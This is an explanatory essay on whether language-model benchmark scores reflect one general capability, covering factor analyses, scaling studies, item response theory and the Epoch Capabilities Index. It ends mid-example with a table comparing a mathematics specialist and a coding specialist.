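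They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Scores on one component, picture puzzles that require completing a visual pattern, correlated with those averages at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the second suggests that ten standard benchmarks can agree with one another and still miss an ability.

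*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of software tools. Ninety-six configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one reasoning-effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The average rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their scores, was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis again kept only one dimension.

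Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. By the formula √(1 − r²), if two models tie on one test, the spread of likely gaps between their scores on another test is 61% of what it would be without the tie if the tests are in the same category, and 73% if they are not. A tie on one mathematics benchmark is therefore not much better evidence about a second mathematics benchmark than about a coding benchmark.

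The table applies the same formula to the typical correlation in each study. It treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes that scores follow bell curves. For Haznitrama and colleagues, the correlation comes from the factor's share of the variance. An average squared loading of 0.75 means a typical loading of 0.87, and two tests with that loading correlate at 0.75.

| Study | Models | Typical correlation between two tests | Spread of gaps left on one test after a tie on the other |
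|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 83% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 68% |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 per pair | 0.73 | 68% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 0.75 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 0.79 | 61% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 0.82 | 57% |

Even at the highest correlation, models that tie on one benchmark keep more than half the spread in their scores on the other. Most of these samples mix models of very different ages, which Epoch AI warns raises correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and two models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and rankings within that narrower range can differ more from one benchmark to the next, an effect called range restriction.

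### A second dimension that separates Claude from other models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component has positive weights on every benchmark and captures about half the variance. The second is borderline in a parallel analysis. Its weights are positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative for video understanding, another visual test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

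The author first described this component as roughly "good at agentic tasks" but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights said it was simply Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 the lowest.

A borderline dimension like this one can matter a lot when people compare labs, because scores on it vary by developer. If a Claude model of that generation tied with an OpenAI model on very hard mathematics, the best guess would be that the Claude model was stronger overall, with a larger lead on agentic tasks. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and labs' priorities change.

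*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale using essentially the same data. It acknowledges that a single number leaves out some differences between models, such as one being better at coding and another at handling images, and cites the Claude dimension as an example.

Mathematics also stands apart in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which estimates a direction of ability for each of a range of school and college subjects. Most of these directions lie close to a general direction, but those for mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly, at both high-school and college level. In Ilić and Gignac's data, by contrast, a mathematics composite had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. It is therefore unclear whether mathematics is an especially good or an especially poor guide to general ability, and the answer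 may depend on the models and on how hard the mathematics is.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer groups models by release date and runs a principal component analysis of their scores on four older benchmarks within each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% among four models released after that. In this last period, developers began to release models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer attributes the decline to labs beginning to specialise, after they had all taken the same approach of training larger models on more data.

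The last figure, 64%, is weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four tests, and calls the result descriptive. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, the first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. The four models might therefore have no general factor at all, or they might be an unlucky draw from a population in which the factor was as strong as in mid-2024. Saturation of older tests such as GSM8K could also have lowered the figure.

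The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported, but it still comes from comparing only eight models with seven. In both periods, parallel analysis retains only one dimension.

Krakauer also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, the coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggests that the skills they test are nearly independent. Only nine models in that comparison have scores on all six benchmarks. With nine models, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to +0.69, so the true value could be close to zero or close to the average in other studies.

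A further argument for specialisation relies on negative correlations that its method produces by itself. Krakauer subtracts the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average, and concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to be offset by low ones elsewhere. If the five remainders are equally variable, their average correlation has to be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

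Zhu's sample is better suited to the question because it is larger and runs to July 2026, long after reasoning models became common. Its first component explains 79% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, which shows no sign of a collapse. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar figure, 75%, also using recent models. These studies used different tests from the older ones, so they cannot rule out a modest decline.

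Some of this strength arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from the scores of 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, adapting a correction for model size from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and the general factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so its direction is uncertain.

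People comparing rival labs mostly need correlations among top models released within a few months of each other. Krakauer's periods come closest to that, with three to eight models each.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The results conflict partly because the studies sampled different models, and an ability that all or none of the sampled models have does not show up in the correlations. ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method based on 18 predefined abilities, attributes the conflict to changing populations of models and to sets of tests that are too narrow. The language-modelling factor found by Burnell and colleagues fits this explanation. Their sample included models with and without instruction tuning, and several of their tasks measured next-word prediction directly. Later studies left out such tasks, so the factor could not reappear.

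Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most popular model families. The effect is not always large. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, with stricter filtering each time.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *Messier* (2026) brings together results from agent benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks with tools. Across five groups of these benchmarks, including programming, research and office workflows, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance. If every pair of groups were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.44, far below the figures for standard tests.

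Across individual agent benchmarks, the first component in *Messier* accounts for only 25 to 34% of the variance, probably in part because of missing data. *Messier* gave a model the average rank on any benchmark where it had no result. These filled-in ranks carry no information about how good the model is, so they weaken the correlations. If a fraction q of the results is present and the gaps fall at random, a true correlation of r shrinks to qr. With half the results missing, 0.73 becomes 0.37. Epoch AI instead filled gaps by copying from the five most similar models. That method can overstate correlations, because it assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks have similar results on the rest.

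*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explains 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which we would expect to agree more than tasks from varied domains. The description implies that the calculation standardized each model's scores across the tasks, which removes any difference in overall level between the models. If so, the 95% means that the same tasks are hard for every model, and it doesn't show whether a model that is good at one task is good at the others.

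The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. One of its criteria was Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark. With so few models for that many benchmarks, even random scores would produce many factors that meet this criterion.

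Parallel analysis can be too strict when one dimension dominates. In Zhu's data, the first component has a variance of 9.53 out of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven together. Parallel analysis required the second component to have a variance of at least 1.57, almost two-thirds of the remainder, but it had only 0.91. A skill that matters for only one or two of the twelve benchmarks could hardly have met this threshold, even if it was real and important to a buyer.

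Zhu therefore tested prediction by hiding one of the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use and estimating each model's score on it from the other eleven. The average of the eleven gave a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the error to 0.43, but gave no advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. If scores on the hidden benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 0.47 standard deviations means that 95% of the gaps between two models with the same average on the other eleven lie within about ±13 points, compared with ±28 points for two models picked at random.

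## Whether the general factor is ability, model size or shared training goals

Scores on different tests could rise together across models for several reasons. Every test may draw on one broad ability. Bigger models, trained with more computing power, may do better at everything. Newer models may too, because the whole field has learned better methods. Developers also train on much the same text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known tests. Each explanation could be partly true, but they imply different things about two models from rival labs that tie in mathematics.

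### What each cause implies for a tie

If one ability drives every score, a precisely measured tie means the two models have the same amount of it. They should be about equal on any other test, including tests that nobody has written yet, however the two labs built them.

If compute is the cause of the general factor, two models that tie on a mathematics benchmark and were trained with similar amounts of compute should also score similarly on other tests. But if a small model ties with a much larger one, the small model's score is probably due partly to its developers' special effort on mathematics, and we would expect the larger model to be ahead on most other tests.

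Release date also matters only indirectly, because later models benefit from methods that have spread between labs. Rival flagship models often come out within months of each other, so progress over time would explain why both beat last year's models but would be almost no help in telling which of the two is better at coding.

Training data can produce correlations between benchmark scores if some developers collect more or better text than others and that text covers many subjects. Text that every model has learned equally well can't produce them. If data explains the correlations, two models that tie in mathematics would also tie in the subjects that both labs' data cover well, but might not in other subjects.

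If labs instead raise each score through separate work, a tie in mathematics shows only that both labs did enough work on mathematics. The tie still suggests parity in coding, because labs that can fund one usually fund the other too, but this inference fails when the labs' priorities differ.

### Compute and capability

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the compute used in training. Researchers normally find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that share a recipe but differ in size, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their theory has two steps:

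S = θ_f log C + ν_f

log-odds of success on a test = β·S + α.

C is training compute and S is a short list of capabilities, three in the main analysis. The values θ_f and ν_f differ between model families, while β and α differ between tests but are the same for every family. Some labs therefore turn compute into capabilities more efficiently than others, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on every test, whoever built them.

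The data fitted this well. The first principal component of the benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the linear fit accounted for over 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

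Even under this theory, models that tie on one test may not tie on others. S contains three numbers, and a single test score gives only one weighted sum of them. The second component emphasises mathematics and coding, so a model from a family trained mostly on code could tie with a general-purpose model on a coding test while having less of the first component. It would then be weaker on most other tests.

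Compute explains much less of the variation in scores across labs than within a model family. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation and the developer's identity for about 14%. About 47% was not explained by compute, developer or release period. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of the differences, although models released since March 2025 may not follow the same pattern.

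The remaining variation was larger in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, after the same adjustments. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the ratio was 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. If they did, a tie in mathematics is weaker evidence of general parity than a tie on a broad test.

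### The case that the general factor is only size

Ruan and colleagues treat the first component as general capability and regard its close link with compute as a point in its favour. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns instead suggests that if the factor follows model size so closely, it may measure size rather than ability.

Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks from Hugging Face's newer leaderboard. The subtasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and naming the shape that drawing code produces. The correlation between scores on pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, using an S-shaped curve, and correlated the prediction errors between subtasks. The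 average correlation fell to 0.48.

Kearns also compared several factor models. An ordinary one produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the subtasks share, and a second that explained 16%. In Kearns's preferred version, an AI model's size influences its abilities, and the relation between abilities and scores is S-shaped. This version produced three large factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first mostly concerns counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning, and the third puzzles with many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

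The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 supports only part of that conclusion. If size accounts for a share s of the variation on every subtask, size alone would make any two subtasks correlate at s, and removing its effect would reduce a correlation of r to (r − s)/(1 − s). For 0.64 to become 0.48, s has to be about 0.31, which is within the range of 0.12 to 0.52 that Kearns found for individual subtasks. Size alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.31, roughly half of what Kearns observed.

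The split into three factors is even weaker evidence, because the preferred version differs from the ordinary one in both the shape of the relation and the control for size. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation but no information about size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The S-shaped relation split the dominant factor, and controlling for size made almost no difference.

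Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general one. Kearns's models allow the factors to correlate, and these three probably do, since all of them rise with model size. Analysts can also rotate a set of factors, which redistributes the shared variance among them without changing how well they fit the data. How evenly the variance is divided therefore depends partly on the method.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, using the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how the hidden subtask related to the rest, and predicting the top 20%'s scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's abilities and 1.47 with components extracted by Ruan and colleagues' method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although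 both methods predicted the same 19 subtasks. Comparing the errors subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

Model size alone predicted the hidden scores far less accurately than either method, with an average error of 3.56. If the estimated abilities reflected only size, they could not have predicted those scores so much better than size did.

Kearns's control may remove too little in one respect, though. It uses the number of parameters, but training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A model trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size uses about ten times the compute, and the control does not adjust for that difference. Some of the remaining 0.48 could therefore be due to compute.

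A better control for size would not settle the question, because size can raise a score only by making the model better at something. Age has a similar effect among schoolchildren, which is why Spearman adjusted for it. A ten-year-old usually beats a six-year-old at both spelling and arithmetic, so a factor extracted from a mixed-age group would correlate closely with age and still reflect real differences in ability. A general factor that correlates with size may likewise be an ability that larger models have more of.

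If we treat Kearns's rank correlations as ordinary ones and give size its average effect, gaps on a subtask between models of equal size have 83% of the spread of gaps between random pairs. If the models also tie on another subtask, this falls to 73%, so a tie adds some information even when the models' sizes are known. When tied models differ in size, the larger one is likely to be ahead on other subtasks. Under the same assumptions, its expected lead on each is 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference in log size, or about 3 points if scores have a standard deviation of 10.

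### Models that share an ancestor

Kearns's 4,395 models also include many of the modified copies that Hardy and colleagues warned about. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) traced 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the same leaderboard to known base models, including 332 to Qwen2.5-14B alone. Models with the same base share most of their training data, so some of the correlation across the leaderboard reflects differences between a modest number of base models.

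Controlling for the number of parameters deals with only part of this. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B are about the same size, but different companies trained them on different data, and the hundreds of models derived from them inherit those differences.

Jin and colleagues also ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. For five of the eight, the first three components spanned almost the same dimensions. The components for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B resembled each other but not those five, and the components for the smallest Qwen2.5 model resembled none of the rest. Jin and colleagues then hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants, and they estimated the hidden scores more accurately from that base's other descendants than from the whole leaderboard.

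Correlations from the leaderboard may therefore not hold for rival labs' models, which usually don't share a base model. The evidence is limited because models built from the same base differ only in what developers did to them afterwards, and their scores may vary in different ways from those of models trained from scratch.

### The deep world and the contingent world

Controlling for model size and ancestry doesn't account for the labs' own goals. Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the "Claudiness" dimension, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of that work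 because customers want models that can do many things.

Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that nothing connects the abilities, and that a model's score on test i is

x_i = b + s_i,

where b reflects how much its lab can spend overall and s_i is how far the lab favours or neglects that particular skill. If the variance of b is three times that of s_i, any two tests correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. With twelve tests, the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance, close to the 79% that Zhu found on twelve real benchmarks. The budget b plays exactly the part that general ability plays in Spearman's model. When Google released Gemini 3 with a table that showed it leading on nineteen diverse benchmarks, either world could have produced that table.

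For two models drawn at random from the same population, a tie is equally informative in both worlds, because the calculation depends only on the correlation. A tie means different things in the two worlds when the evaluator knows something about the labs or asks about a task outside the usual tests. In the deep world, two models with equal ability should also be about equal on a task that neither lab has thought about. In the contingent world, a tie in mathematics means that b + s_maths is the same for both. A lab with a smaller budget can reach the same total by favouring mathematics, but its model will then tend to be behind on everything else. In this world, the tie is no evidence of which model is better at a task that neither lab has worked on.

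AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict loosely filtered web text and beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham considers the Claude dimension slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. Even that is inconclusive, because training on such data might also improve a model at other things.

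*ADELE technical blog* applies ADeLe Team's criticism of narrow sets of tests to Burnham, whose benchmarks it describes as mostly reasoning and mathematics. It also argues that saying language models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with calling them "jagged", or surprisingly uneven. But both descriptions can be true, because models that tie on one test can still differ widely on another, even when the tests correlate strongly.

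### Attempts to tell the worlds apart

Burnham proposes finding a test of something unusual that models could not have seen in training, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. The scores should follow it in the deep world but have little to do with it in the contingent world, where no lab would have paid for the skill.

Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual for a model, because they don't know what developers trained it on. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models". If the choice of tests depends on what current models can do, neither existing tests nor new ones are a neutral sample of tasks.

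A test from 2026, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, comes close to what Burnham asked for. Models play an obscure, mostly card-based board game ten times and can keep notes between games. A model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it reaches in the better of its last two games. In early experiments, models hardly improved with practice and stayed well below an expert human. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average outplayed the median human participant. Astra's first results relied heavily on one powerful card, so Epoch AI banned the card and published a score from a run without it.

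Strong play at a game that labs probably did not train on is consistent with the deep world. But newer models are better at nearly everything, and labs may well have trained them on other long games or on taking useful notes. Comparing models from different labs with the same overall capability would be more informative, because in the deep world they should play about equally well. Epoch AI allows this comparison by plotting each model's score against the score predicted by Epoch's capability index. Small differences should be interpreted cautiously because scores depend on the test's settings. When models had to summarise their working memory sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

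Another approach is to remove differences in preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that developers distort comparisons when they train models with knowledge of the test tasks, even if they never use the test questions. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) therefore gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks by training them on that benchmark's practice questions before testing them.

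Before this training, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, and afterwards 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. If scores follow bell curves, these rates of agreement correspond to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93. Trained models that tied on one benchmark would then have 37% of the full spread of scores on another, compared with 68% for the models as their developers released them.

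The models' ranking after the extra training partly reflected differences that existed before it. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. Base models that predicted this text better before the extra training tended to score higher on the benchmarks afterward.

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the dominant component rose with compute. Kearns's objection applies here too, since the experiment does not show that a single factor would dominate among models of similar size.

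*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with almost no new training material. The method trains a model on one example question and then lets it practise on the rest of the benchmark by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were much closer after this practice than before. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so part of the original difference in rankings probably came from how familiar each model was with the form of the questions.

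These training results fit a mixture of the two worlds. The potential to become good at a task looks fairly general, but a released model's skill also depends on what its developer prepared it for. Two models that tie in mathematics may have equal potential and equal preparation, or one may have more potential and the other better preparation. Giving both models the same further training would help distinguish these cases, but some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to train their models.

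## Item response theory and single capability scales

A percentage score depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so 70% on one mathematics test may reflect less ability than 40% on another. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, separates the two. It uses a record of which questions each test-taker got right to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty on a single scale. Two AI models can then have equal ability estimates even if they have never taken the same test. This can look like general parity because the estimates can draw on dozens of benchmarks.

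### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version has one parameter for each question, its difficulty b. If a language model has ability θ, its chance of answering correctly is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7.

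Suppose model A has an ability of 1, model B has an ability of 0, and both take three questions:

| | Easy (b = −1) | Medium (b = 0) | Hard (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |

The one-unit gap in ability produces a difference of 23 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer on the medium question and 15 on each of the others. On a question far too easy for both models, the difference would be almost zero, which is a form of the ceiling effect.

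In this version, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many questions it gets right, so two models with the same score on the same questions get the same estimate. If A and B each got two of the three right, their estimates would be equal even if A missed the hard question and B missed the easy one.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

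P = σ(a(θ − b)).

If the medium question has a discrimination of 2, A's chance rises to 88% and B's stays at 50%, so the gap grows to 38 points. With a discrimination of 0.5, the gap shrinks to 12 points. In this version, a right answer counts towards a model's ability in proportion to the question's discrimination, so two models with the same number of right answers can have different abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the simpler version on all eight.

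A third parameter, c, allows for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

If the hard question offers four options, c is about 0.25. With a discrimination of 1, A's chance of answering correctly rises to 45% and B's to 34%, so guessing cuts the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 11.

### Estimating everything at once

The models' abilities and the questions' difficulties are both unknown at the start. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a common way to estimate them. The computer starts from a rough guess, holds the questions' parameters fixed and finds the abilities that best explain the answers. Then it holds the abilities fixed and finds the best parameters for the questions, and it repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The problem can have several solutions, so the estimates may not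 settle on the best one.

The answers also don't determine where zero is on the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. If the formula includes discrimination, the analyst also has to choose the size of the unit.

Two models can be compared without a shared test if a third model has taken both of their tests. Suppose model C scored 73% on test X, model D scored 27% on test Y, and model E scored 50% on X and 12% on Y. If all the questions within a test are equally hard, the one-parameter formula converts each score into the distance between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. E is level with X and 2 units below Y, so Y is 2 units harder than X. C is 1 unit above X. D is 1 unit below Y, which also puts it 1 unit above X, so it is tied with C.

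The comparison relies heavily on E. Suppose that X tests mathematics, Y tests coding, and E is a mathematics specialist. A more typical model that scored 50% on X might have scored 27% on Y. Y would then be only 1 unit harder than X, and D would be 1 unit behind C. Real indices use many linking models, so the models' peculiarities partly cancel out unless most of them share the same one.

### Elo-style points and error bars

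Some evaluators convert abilities into points like those of the Elo system, which rates chess players. If player A has a rating of S_A and player B has S_B, A's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the Elo formula is the one-parameter formula with different units. On a test, the question replaces the opponent. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%, and a 100-point lead would raise it to 64%. One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points. CAISI also uses item response theory to estimate overall capability.

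The precision of an ability estimate depends on how many questions the model answers and how closely their difficulty matches its ability. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's probability of answering it correctly. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a question the model gets right half the time contributes 0.25, while one it gets right 90% of the time contributes 0.09. The table gives the 95% interval for the difference in ability between two tied models, assuming all questions have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulties are known exactly.

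| Questions | Both models near 50% | Both models near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±152 points | ±254 points |
| 200 | ±68 points | ±113 points |
| 1,000 | ±30 points | ±51 points |

If two models tie at around 90% on a 40-question benchmark, one could still have more than four times the other's odds of success on every question.

Evaluators can use fewer questions by choosing each one based on the model's results so far. With this method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten questions to recover a model's full score on several of their benchmarks. But they first needed answers from many models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, and those estimates can be poor. When they fitted the formula separately to two halves of their models, the 25 questions on one benchmark that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other.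 A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme values towards the average raised this to 68%. Asking the same model the same questions again does not solve this problem because, as Takayama and Shimizu note, it adds no new test-takers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, treating each benchmark as if it were one question with a percentage for an answer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, the equation is

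score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where α_b, the benchmark's slope, plays the part of discrimination. C_m stands for how capable the model is, and D_b for how hard the benchmark is. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores that a complete table would hold. They left out models with three scores or fewer, and they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview* the index itself is an independent product.

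The equation accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores. Its mean squared error is 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. If the errors for different models are independent, two models with the same capability will typically differ by about 14 points on any one benchmark, and 95% of such differences will lie within ±27 points. Some of this difference comes from noise or from how testers ran the models, and the rest comes from real strengths and weaknesses that aren't captured by a single number.

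The paper also compared the index with the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which was not used to build the index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained the most, at 97%, but only about ten models had both results. On this evidence, two models that tie on the index are more likely to perform similarly on long software tasks than two that tie on a typical benchmark.

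Another check compared benchmarks whose scores the labs publish with benchmarks whose scores they don't. If labs tune their models for the tests they advertise, capability should look higher on the first group. It did, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the frontier, but chance could easily have produced this gap. The figure is also an average over all the models, so one lab may have tuned heavily even if several others did not.

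*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. It also points out that treating each benchmark as one question is arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve of score against capability rises.

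The current index covers 41 benchmarks and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best fit. The two anchor models have no error bars because they define the scale. The same ECI gain can raise expected scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A rise from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

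### A weighted average instead

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average and does not estimate item difficulty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 combines nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The firm chooses the weights of individual tests, which range from 5% to 15%. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, counts for 15%, and HLE-Diamond, a set of reasoning and knowledge questions, counts for 10%. A model that leads another by 10 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and trails it by 15 on HLE-Diamond therefore gets the same index score if their other results are equal.

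In a weighted average, a rise from 45% to 55% counts the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. In item response theory, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the second rise represents three times as large a gain in ability (1.21 units against 0.40), because removing two-thirds of a model's remaining mistakes takes more ability. A weighted average also needs a result for every model on every test, while the ECI can handle missing results.

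When two models tie on a weighted average, readers can check which strengths offset which weaknesses. This is harder with the ECI, because a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability depends on the benchmark's slope and on how close the model's score is to 50%, and the slope is itself estimated from all the other models.

### How opposite strengths produce the same ability

Both kinds of index can give the same number to very different models. Suppose a test has 100 mathematics questions and 100 coding questions, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. One model has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and another has the reverse:

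| | Mathematics | Coding | Total right | Estimated single ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 88% | 50% | 138 of 200 | 0.80 |
| Coding specialist | 50% | 88% | 138 of 200 | 0.80 |

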